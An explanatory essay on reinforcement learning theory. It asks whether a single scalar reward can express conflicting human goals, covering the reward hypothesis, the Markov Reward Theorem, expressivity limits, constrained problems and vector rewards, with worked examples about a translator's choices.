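# Can a Single Reward Signal Represent Conflicting Human Values, and What Do Learned Value Functions Add?

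## What are rewards and value functions, and what is in dispute?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to find out by trial and error which behavior brings the largest total reward. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals and people learn from pleasure and pain.

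People care about many things that conflict with each other, but the reward is a single number. Researchers have long argued about whether one number can represent all of those things. A separate argument is about the value function, which is an estimate, learned from experience, of how much reward will follow from the current state. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both use the word "value".

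### The basic terms

Take a translator at a desk at six in the evening. She is hungry, and a translation due the next morning needs another hour. She can leave for a restaurant now and let the work go, or finish first and eat afterwards. Suppose the evening comes in half-hour steps and each step carries a reward, on an arbitrary scale:

| Step | Leave now | Finish first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | walk to the restaurant: 0 | work while hungry: −1 |
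| 2 | order and wait: 0 | complete the translation: 4 |
| 3 | eat: 10 | walk to the restaurant: 0 |
| 4 | | order and wait: 0 |
| 5 | | eat: 10 |

The *state*, written sₜ, is her situation at step t: where she is, how hungry she is, and how many pages remain. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives the usual assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The past can still matter under this assumption, because the description of the state can include things like a promise she made to the client that morning.

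A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. "Leave as soon as hungry" and "finish, then eat" are two policies.

The *reward* rₜ is the number the agent receives at step t. It is a scalar reward, meaning a single number, and in most of the literature it is also a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. In lecture slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it at will. This applies even to a pleasure that seems to be a person's own, since the translator can decide whether to eat but not how good the food tastes. The slides add that a reinforcement learning agent is not a whole animal and that an animal would contain many such agents along with other parts, so even the standard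 account allows for more than one reward inside one person.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away has the weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, leaving now has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and finishing first has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 9.16, so she should stay at the desk. With γ = 0.5 and the same rewards, the returns are 2.5 and about 1.6, so she should go and eat. Murphy reads the discount as an assumption that the whole interaction may end at any step with probability 1 − γ. On that reading, a translator with γ = 0.9 plans as if she had about ten steps left, and one with γ = 0.5 plans as if she had about two. So apparent weakness of will could come from the discount as easily as from the rewards.

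The *value function* is the expected return from a state, if the agent follows its policy from there:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

E stands for the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the translator leaves now and is sure of a table, the value is 8.1 as she sets out, 9 once she sits down, and 10 with the plate in front of her. She receives no reward on the walk, but the value is already positive and rises as the meal gets closer. The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

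An agent usually does not know these averages and has to learn them, which it does from the *prediction error*. Any return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step, so the agent can check an estimate after one step, without waiting for the evening to end:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If everything goes as expected, the walk produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. If she arrives to find the kitchen closed and the best she can still get is a sandwich, she is in a state worth 3, and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 8.1 = −5.4. The agent can learn from this error before any meal has been eaten or missed. It moves its old estimate a small part of the way towards the new evidence. If that part is a tenth, the value of setting out drops from 8.1 to 7.56. If the kitchen is closed one evening in five, repeated corrections, made smaller over time, bring the estimate to about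 7.0, the true average.

### Reward, value and "values"

The reward comes when she eats, and the value is the reward she can already expect as she puts on her coat. Both are in the same units because a value is only a forecast of rewards.

Asking about the translator's values, in the ordinary sense, means asking how much she cares about her health, her duty to a client, and her friends. She could use these standards to judge the whole evening, and also to judge that the numbers in the table are wrong. For example, the table has no entry for a friend waiting for her at the restaurant. A value function learned from the table can therefore be perfectly accurate by the table's numbers and still not account for the friend.

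To make the reward account for the friend, someone has to change it, for instance by adding a bonus at the end of the first step for arriving on time. With a bonus of 1, leaving now scores 9.1 and staying scores 9.16, so she stays at her desk. With a bonus of 2, she goes. Her choice depends largely on how much friendship is worth relative to finished work, which the mathematics of reinforcement learning does not determine.

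Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an animal has to satisfy many drives, including hunger, thirst, the avoidance of pain and social norms. An agent with a scalar reward must either pursue only one of these or maximise a single number that combines them, called a scalarisation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that one reward ultimately fails, but concedes that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number. If food matters more on some days than on others, the state can include how hungry the translator is, and the reward for eating can increase with hunger. The disagreement is about which goals no such formula can capture.

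### Two hypotheses about reward

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated what researchers now call the *reward hypothesis*. This optimistic view is that whatever people mean by "goals and purposes" can fairly be described as maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number the agent receives, the scalar reward (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*).

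That wording contains three assumptions, and a person might reject any one of them and accept the others. "Expected value" means that only the average counts, so a safe evening and a risky one with the same average return are equally good. "Cumulative sum" means that the worth of an evening is the sum of the worth of its steps. "Scalar" means that friendship and finished work can be traded off at some rate.

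In their slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Murphy thinks whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate reject it for scalar Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues identify the exact conditions a set of preferences must meet for it to hold.

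The *reward-is-enough* thesis is newer and makes a different claim. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed it in a 2021 paper, *Reward is Enough*. In the wording that Vamplew and colleagues quote, intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be seen as "subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that an agent has them because they help it collect more reward from its surroundings. The paper lists these abilities as knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. One of its examples is a squirrel, whose reward might be survival time, reproductive success or the avoidance of pain. To maximise such a reward well, the squirrel would need to see, to remember and to deal with other squirrels, and according to the thesis this explains why it has those abilities.

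The reward hypothesis is about goals, and the 2021 thesis is about where abilities come from. Neither implies the other. A single crude reward such as survival time might be enough to produce memory, cunning and even language, even if some of what people want can't be written as a reward. It might also be possible to write every goal as a reward without any agent ever becoming intelligent by pursuing one. Bowling and colleagues connect the two subjects using a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. Someone who doubts the definition can accept the hypothesis without accepting that conclusion.

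Both claims do assume that reward is a single number. The one-sentence statement of the 2021 thesis doesn't mention this assumption, and some readers complained that Vamplew and colleagues were attacking a position nobody held. Vamplew and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that *Reward is Enough* defines reward as a scalar a few pages in and also cites Sutton's hypothesis. That seems right. Silver and colleagues even say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, which is how they mean to deal with conflict. Vamplew and colleagues grant that a scalar is enough for some abilities on the list, such as imitation, and mainly dispute the claim for others, including social intelligence.

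### What one reward can express, and what a value function adds

Neither hypothesis mentions value functions, because the states, rewards and discount already determine each policy's expected return, and therefore the ranking of policies, whether or not anyone has computed it. For a translator who has learned nothing yet, finishing first still beats leaving now by 9.16 to 8.1. If that ranking is a poor match for what she cares about, a better learning method will only bring her to the wrong policy sooner. Whether some reward would give the right ranking is the question of what one reward can express. The evidence on it comes from theorems, philosophical arguments about whether values can be compared at all, and studies of reward signals in the brain.

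A learned value function can help an agent reach a good policy with less experience or computation. An agent can manage without one by trying out whole policies, adding up the reward each collects, keeping the best and varying it. This wastes a lot of information, because an agent that sees only the evening's total reward cannot tell whether the walk, the order or the closed kitchen was to blame. With a value function, the agent gets a correction at the restaurant door, before the evening is over. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, gave Dwarkesh Patel the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong, before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he also said that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", though more slowly.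 He also compared human emotions to a value function, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Whether a single reward can represent conflicting values is a separate question from whether a value function helps an agent learn. An experiment that compares training with and without a value function normally uses the same reward in both cases, so it can show which agent learns faster but not whether the reward was worth maximising. A proof that some goal has no scalar reward leaves open whether value functions speed up learning for goals that do have one. Readers may confuse the two questions if they reason that humans cope with conflicting values and have something like a value function, so an AI system with a good value function would cope as well.

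A value function also cannot recover separate objectives from a reward that has merged them, because a value is an average of sums of rewards. If each reward is one number, so is each sum, and so is the average. The translator's rewards can be split into a part for food and hunger and a part for work. At γ = 0.9, finishing first is worth about 5.56 in food and 3.6 in work, and leaving now is worth 8.1 in food and nothing in work. An agent that receives only the combined reward learns the totals, 9.16 and 8.1. Infinitely many pairs add up to 9.16, so the agent cannot work out the two parts from the total.

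This matters when priorities change. Suppose a doctor tells the translator that regular meals should count double. Leaving now is then worth 16.2 and finishing first about 14.7, so the ranking flips. An agent that kept the two parts separate can calculate this immediately, while an agent with only the combined figures has to relearn them over more evenings under the new reward. Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about agents in general: seeing the separate objectives lets an agent learn about goals it does not currently have, which an agent that sees only a scalar cannot readily do.

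A neural network that predicts the combined return well may track hunger and unfinished pages separately inside, because both help the prediction, and some methods learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. But the network still outputs one number for each state, and the distribution still describes only one quantity. If the reward never included the friend at the restaurant, predicting future reward more accurately won't make the agent take the friend into account. For that, the agent needs a different signal, either a single reward that includes the friend or a vector reward, which is a list with one entry per objective and allows a separate value function for each. With a vector reward, the translator can see how each choice affects food, work and friendship, but she still has to decide between them.

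## When can a single reward express everything an agent wants?

A bonus of one or two points was enough to include the translator's friend in the reward, and someone could add the translator's client, health and sleep in the same way. That shows that one number can represent some mixed goals, but not that it can represent all of them. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a suitable reward exactly when it obeys five conditions, or axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mid-twentieth-century theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth is new.

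### Goals as preferences over histories

The proof needs a precise meaning for "goals and purposes", so Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences over histories. A *history* is a finite record of what the agent observed and did, such as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂. Each observation-action pair is a *transition*, written t, and t·h is the history h with t placed in front. Because the same action can have different outcomes, the preferences cover probability distributions over histories, which are like lottery tickets. One ticket might give the translator an 80% chance of noodles and a 20% chance of a closed kitchen. A ≿ B means she likes ticket A at least as much as ticket B, and A ∼ B means she is indifferent between them.

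A goal in this sense is a ranking of every possible ticket, including ones she could never get in her town. Her surroundings and her policy together determine which ticket she holds.

Comparing policies requires a further assumption, because an agent may go on acting indefinitely. The translator prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂ if, beyond some length of history, she always prefers the tickets π₁ produces to those π₂ produces. For example, an evening course in Portuguese makes her evenings worse all winter, but she can still prefer the policy of attending it if, after some month, she always prefers the record with the course to the record without it.

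By the same test applied to reward, one policy is at least as good as another if its expected cumulative reward stays at least as high from some step onwards. The discount in this sum is a function, γ(t), because it may differ from one transition to the next. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the rewards are added without discounting. A transition with a discount of 0 ends the episode, because nothing after it counts. A reward expresses the goal when the two tests rank all policies the same way.

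David Abel, who co-wrote the theorem, accepts that other setups are possible. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call the rule for comparing policies one natural view among several. One of the disputed cases below depends on that rule.

### The four axioms of rational choice

*Completeness* requires the translator to rank every pair of tickets, so that A ≿ B, B ≿ A, or both. She can be indifferent between noodles and soup, because then both hold. She violates the axiom only if she cannot rank two options at all, which is easier to imagine when the options are justice and mercy than when they are dinners.

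*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If she likes noodles at least as much as soup, and soup at least as much as a sandwich, she must like noodles at least as much as the sandwich.

*Independence* requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. In symbols, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the translator prefers noodles to soup, but the kitchen may close before her order gets through, in which case she gets a sandwich whatever she ordered. The sandwich is equally likely either way, so it gives her no reason to switch to soup. According to Bowling and colleagues, early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern found this axiom implausible, and some goals that involve limits on risk do violate it.

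*Continuity* requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, some probability p makes her indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If noodles are the best dinner and the sandwich is the worst, some odds must make her indifferent between the gamble and the soup. She therefore cannot value anything so highly that she would refuse even the smallest chance of losing it to gain something less important. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that someone who gives up continuity but keeps the other requirements gets a list of rewards in strict order of priority.

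The *von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* states that preferences obey these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each ticket and has two properties: A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The utilities can be worked out from the break-even points. Suppose noodles have a utility of 1 and the sandwich 0. If the translator is indifferent between getting the soup for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of noodles and a 30% chance of the sandwich, the soup has a utility of 0.7, and she should prefer it to a gamble with only a 60% chance of noodles. She could instead give noodles 100 and the sandwich 50, which would put the soup at 85. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. A figure such as 0.7 therefore has no meaning by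 itself, as Abel and Ho point out, but only through the ranking it helps to produce.

Real people break these axioms, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behavior of someone pursuing it, and that their result concerns goals that someone can express rationally. This defends the theorem but limits its scope. If the translator's actual choices are inconsistent, the theorem applies only to a consistent version of what she wants, and it doesn't provide a method for constructing that version.

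### Paying out the change in utility

A utility function scores whole histories, while a reward has to arrive step by step. With the four axioms in place, one formula closes the gap. After the history h, pay the agent for the transition t whatever that transition adds to the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose the empty history has a utility of 0, finishing a translation has 4, finishing it and then eating dinner has 14, and eating dinner with the work undone has only 7, because the translator feels guilty. Let each reward be the change in utility. If she works first, she receives 4 for the work and 14 − 4 = 10 for the dinner, 14 in all. If she goes straight to dinner, she receives 7. The intermediate utilities always cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. Maximising expected total reward therefore also maximises expected utility,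 and the reward hypothesis holds without further argument.

The same dinner earns a reward of 10 on one evening and 7 on another, so whoever assigns the reward has to know what came before, which in general means remembering the entire history. With only ten possible transitions, there are 10²⁰ different histories of twenty steps. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer, may be unable to compute such a reward. The formula also assumes a known utility u for every history, so it moves the whole difficulty into the utility function. The interesting question is therefore what Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition, can express.

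### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

For a Markov reward to work, a transition has to affect all possible futures in the same simple way. It can add a fixed amount, and it can shrink the importance of everything that follows by a fixed factor, but it cannot do anything else. So the difference between two futures A and B, once t has come first, must be γ(t) times the difference without it:

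u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues restate this without utilities, as a condition on preferences alone. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side into the utility of a gamble, and the result is the axiom of *temporal γ-indifference*:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Let t be a half-hour wait at a bus stop, A a good dinner and B an evening of ironing. With γ(t) = 1, both gambles are coin flips. The first gives either the wait followed by dinner or ironing straight away, and the second gives either the wait followed by ironing or dinner straight away. In both gambles, the wait, dinner and ironing each have a 50% chance. The axiom requires the translator to be indifferent between the gambles, so she must not mind whether the wait comes before dinner or before ironing. With γ(t) = 0.9, the outcome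 with the wait has a probability of about 52.6% in each gamble, and the immediate outcome about 47.4%. Dinner is now more likely in the first gamble, which exactly makes up for it coming later.

Hunger can break this axiom. Suppose the record of the evening contains only entries such as "eats dinner" and "takes a walk". At six o'clock the translator prefers dinner to a walk, but once she has eaten, she prefers the walk to a second dinner. The first dinner reversed her ranking, and multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot change its sign. Adding her hunger to the state solves the problem, because dinner while hungry and dinner while full are then different transitions.

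The axiom also allows only one discount for each transition. If the translator's appetite discounts the future by a factor of 0.5 per step and her ambition by 0.9, each obeys the axiom separately, but their sum does not, because no single discount factor is right for both. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that combining objectives with different discounts requires a reward that depends on the history.

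Earlier versions of the condition appear in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). Under its memorylessness axiom, putting the same transition before two futures never changes their preference order. Bowling and colleagues show that this amounts to temporal γ-indifference with discounts above 1 allowed. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's stronger axiom, additivity, corresponds to a discount of exactly 1.

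With all five axioms stated, the *Markov Reward Theorem* is short. Preferences obey them if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that u represents the preferences in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), the usual return with a discount that can vary between transitions.

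The first four axioms give a utility function u, which we can shift so that the empty history has utility 0. Let the reward r(t) be u(t), the utility of the history that contains only the transition t. Setting A to the history h and B to the empty history in the fifth axiom then gives u(t·h) + γ(t)·0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the equation in the theorem. Conversely, if the equation holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Setting them equal and rearranging gives the fifth axiom. The proof does not show whether anyone's goals obey the axioms.

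The preferences determine the discount as well as the reward, so an engineer who picks γ = 0.99 to make training stable is also making a claim about the goal. Because the theorem holds in both directions, anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* and say that designers should ask whether it is appropriate.

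### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Two years before the theorem was published, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) reached a more negative result from a different starting point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of state-action sequences of a fixed length. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if each of them has the highest possible value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. For all three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues found cases where no Markov reward works, and they sorted these failures into two types.

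In the *steady-state* type, Alice cares about what Bob would do in a place he never reaches. Suppose she wants him to stay in the library, but also wants it to be true that he would refuse to bet if he were ever in a casino. A Bob who stays in the library but would bet in a casino has the same history as the Bob she wants. Rewards depend on what happens, so both receive the same total reward.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their assumption that two policies must rank equally if they produce identical distributions over histories. Alice's task ranks two such policies differently. Bowling and colleagues also object to defining goals by policies, because achieving such a goal takes no intelligence beyond carrying out the policy that defines it. That is a fair point about most tasks, but people do seem to care about character. Someone may want to be a person who would refuse a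 bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. Under the theorem, this wish doesn't count as a goal because of the assumption about policies, not because of any axiom.

In the *entailment* type, whether an action is right depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose Alice wants Bob to eat fish at one meal and meat at the other, in either order, and the state records only whether it is lunch or dinner. A Markov reward consists of four numbers, for fish at lunch, meat at lunch, fish at dinner and meat at dinner. The two acceptable plans together use each number once, and so do the two unacceptable plans, fish twice and meat twice. Both pairs therefore have the same combined return, so no choice of numbers can give both acceptable plans a higher return than both unacceptable ones. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a post on DeepMind's website about the same work, give a spatial version in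 which a robot should go all the way round a grid, clockwise or counterclockwise. A clockwise step is right only if the robot was already moving clockwise, which cannot be determined from its position alone.

This type breaks the fifth axiom. A meat dinner is better than a fish dinner after a fish lunch but worse after a meat lunch, so at least one of the two lunches has reversed the ranking of the dinners.

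The fix is the same as for hunger. If the state at dinner also records what Bob had for lunch, the reward can be 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, showed that a simple way of constructing states resolves the entailment case in general. *Rewarding Behaviors* automates a related step with an algorithm that takes a history-dependent reward, written in a suitable notation, and builds an equivalent problem with a Markov reward. The added memory makes the state larger. Remembering one meal adds little, but a goal that depended on every earlier meal would need the complete memory that the change-in-utility formula needed. Adding memory does not help with the library and the casino, because a record of Bob's past actions does not show what he would have done.

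Abel and colleagues also measured how often such failures occur by testing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in toy worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Exceptions are therefore easy to find mathematically, but random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so the experiment is weak evidence about human goals.

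The testing method solves a system of linear inequalities in polynomial time and either returns a reward that captures the task or shows that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using a negative result as a warning that the state leaves out something the task depends on.

### The agent's own goals and a designer's goals

The translator pursues her own goals, while Bob pursues Alice's. Bowling and colleagues treat these as two versions of the hypothesis. With *subjective goals*, the preferences concern the agent's own observations and actions, from which the agent could compute the reward. With *objective goals*, the preferences belong to a designer who has a separate stream of observations and sends the agent a signal. "Objective" here means only that the goal comes from outside the agent, not that it is impartial or correct.

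A publisher who commissions the translation is a designer in this sense. The publisher hears from readers whether the book reads well, while the translator may never meet them. If the publisher's preferences over its observations satisfy the five axioms, the theorem gives a Markov reward for those observations. In this version, the designer applies the discount before sending the reward signal, so the agent only has to add up the rewards it receives.

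The designer can also remember what the agent's state leaves out. If Alice keeps track of Bob's lunch, she can give him a reward of 1 for a varied day and 0 otherwise, even if Bob's own state records only the time of day. Both acceptable plans then earn 1 and both unacceptable plans earn 0, so the reward that was impossible before is now possible. But it is confusing for Bob, because fish at dinner sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, and he can't tell why from his state.

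Abel and colleagues found a further difficulty for designers who define a task by policies. Such a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer may need to know in advance which environment the agent will be in. A goal that meets the conditions of the Markov Reward Theorem avoids this problem because it ranks histories without reference to any environment, so the same reward works in all of them.

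### From existence to a usable reward

Bowling and colleagues provide a procedure for constructing a reward once we know that one exists. It ranks all single transitions, and all transitions occurring twice in a row, from worst to best, then finds the break-even odds for each, as in the soup example. These odds give the utilities, and the utility of a single transition is its reward. The discount comes from comparing one occurrence with two: γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If an hour of work is worth 4 to the translator and two hours in a row are worth 7.6, her discount for that hour is 0.9.

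A computer that can look up any preference can do this quickly. With a thousand possible observations and ten actions, a person would have to rank about 20,000 items and attach precise odds to each, with no inconsistencies, and a camera can produce far more than a thousand different images. The method of Abel and colleagues has a similar limitation. In a small grid world, a standard learning algorithm trained on a reward produced by their method quickly found an acceptable policy. But the method required a list of acceptable policies to begin with, so someone already had to know what good behavior looked like.

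Practitioners have struggled to specify good rewards even for toy problems such as Hungry-Thirsty. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a user study in which 11 people chose between candidate reward functions for this problem. Their success rate at picking one that produced good behavior rose by 41% when they could see a score for how well each candidate agreed with a person's ranking of outcomes. The study is small, but its participants only had to recognise a good reward, which should be easier than inventing one.

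A correct reward can also be very hard to learn from. Abel and colleagues distinguish the reward's role in defining a task from its role in guiding the agent towards a solution. Their results and the Markov Reward Theorem concern only the first role. For example, an agent might get a reward of 1 for opening a lock with a six-digit code and 0 for every failed attempt. This reward expresses the goal perfectly, but it gives no hint after a wrong guess, so an agent that tries codes in random order, without repeating any, needs about half a million attempts on average.

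## Which goals can a single reward not express?

Some goals are hard to achieve but easy to write as a reward, such as opening a six-digit lock. Other goals are hard to write as a reward even when the agent has only three plans to choose from.

Suppose the translator has a free Saturday and cares about her work and her friends. She can work all day (A), do some of each and lose hours to travelling (B), or see friends all day (C). The scores for (work, friends) are A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10). No day beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another.

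The simplest scalarisation is a weighted sum. If work has weight w, between 0 and 1, and friends have weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w) and B always scores 4. At least one weight must be a half or more, so the better of A and C scores at least 5, and B never wins. Vamplew and colleagues raise this problem against scalar rewards. B is in a concave region, or dent, of the front, and no linear weighting favours the options there.

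But B is a sensible choice for someone who judges each Saturday by its lower-scoring objective, because A and C are then worth 0 and B is worth 4.

### Remembering the running totals

A scalar reward that depends only on the latest step can express this goal if the state includes the day's running totals for work and friends. The reward is 0 until the evening and then equals the lower of the two totals, so B earns 4 and the other plans earn nothing.

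In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe the same construction for a goal with a threshold and list its drawbacks. An agent that receives no reward until the end learns slowly. In an unpredictable environment it also needs the separate totals to choose well, and they ask why an agent with that information should learn only from a single number. The delay can be partly avoided, because the change-in-utility formula can reward the agent whenever the lower total rises. On plan B, a morning of work brings no reward, but the afternoon with friends does. Their other objection seems fair, but it concerns how efficiently the agent learns, not whether the reward expresses the goal.

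A reward can also make B optimal by giving 1 for every action B prescribes and 0 for anything else. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that some Markov reward can make any chosen policy optimal, provided the policy never randomises and depends only on the current state. This makes the question trivial, so they use a stricter standard that requires the reward to rank all policies as the goal does. Their main reason is that a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the others matters too.

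### Average utility and the utility of the average

Suppose the translator tosses a coin each Saturday morning, and works if it lands heads or sees friends if it lands tails. Her averages are (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives. If only averages matter, B is no longer on the Pareto front, which becomes the straight line from A to C. Randomising removes every concave region in this way, so the objection about concave regions applies only when the agent cannot randomise or when the results of single runs matter.

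| Policy | Average for work | Average for friends | Equally weighted sum | Average of each day's worse score | Worse of the two averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C, 50/50 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A or C, 60/40 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The last two columns rank the coin toss differently. An agent that maximises *average utility* scores each day by its worse objective and then averages the scores, so it picks B. An agent that maximises the *utility of the average* averages each objective over many days and then takes the worse average, so it picks the coin toss. In research on multiple objectives, these quantities are called the expected scalarised return and the scalarised expected return, respectively.

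A scalar reward can express only average utility. The expected return of the coin toss between A and C is the average of their expected returns, so it cannot be higher than both. This holds for every scalar reward, even one that depends on the whole history, as long as a day of work earns the same reward whether or not it was chosen by a coin toss. No such reward can make an agent strictly prefer a mixture to each of the options in it.

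Skalse and Abate consider goals that depend only on the average return for each objective. They prove that a Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out maximising the worse average, except in degenerate cases, such as when the same objective always has the lower average. It also rules out maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold.

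Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group in which each member's preferences and the group's collective preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He showed that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, the objectives take the place of the members. Their theorem does not cover the translator who judges each Saturday separately, because her goal is not a function of the averages.

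### Constraints on an average

People often state conflicting goals as a target and a limit. Suppose the translator wants to do as much work as possible while keeping her average score for friends at 4 or higher. Working every Saturday breaks the limit, and always choosing B meets it but scores only 4 for work. The best policy is to choose randomly between A, with a 60% chance, and C, with a 40% chance, which averages exactly 4 for friends and 6 for work.

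No weighted sum makes this policy the only optimal one. If work has the larger weight, the agent works every Saturday, and if friends have the larger weight, it never works. At equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer 60/40 to working all the time. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the right weights solve such problems the "scalarization fallacy". He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent adapts.

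An ordinary problem with one Markov reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. In a constrained problem, a ban on randomising can lower the best achievable score. In this example it lowers the best score for work from 6 to 4, and Szepesvári shows that the loss can be as large as the whole difference between the best and worst policies. With one constraint, the agent never has to randomise in more than one state, but he admits that this can still be hard to defend to a customer whose treatment depends on chance.

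Szepesvári still finds a way to reuse single-reward methods by continually changing the weights during learning. The algorithm raises the weight on friends when their average falls below 4 and lowers it when the average is above 4. The policy changes in small steps, and the weights have to change faster than it does. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy then settled on the right mixture. With slow weights, which he says nearly all comparable published methods used, the policy kept swinging between the extremes. The agent maximises a single number at any moment, but the algorithm has to estimate each objective's average separately to adjust the weights, so it is poor evidence that one fixed reward is enough.

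In the same example, the constrained goal violates the independence axiom. The goal ranks B above A because A breaks the limit. A half-and-half mixture of A and C averages (5, 5), while the same mixture of B and C averages (2, 7). Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with A has more work, so the preference reverses, which independence forbids.

Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the 60/40 policy is the best option, B is the middle one and A is the worst. The 60/40 policy only just meets the limit, so adding even a one-in-a-million chance of A violates the limit and makes the gamble worse than B. With no chance of A, the gamble is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that constrained goals can fall outside their definition of a rational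 goal.

A vector reward with limits on its totals can specify acceptable behavior that a single reward cannot. The goal of eating fish at one meal and meat at the other had no Markov reward when the state recorded only the time of day, but two rewards can express it. One gives 1 for each meat meal and must total at least 1, and the other gives −1 for each meat meal and must total at least −1. Only plans with exactly one meat meal satisfy both. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that some set of rewards and limits can separate acceptable from unacceptable deterministic policies as long as no acceptable policy visits every state and action exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. This never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

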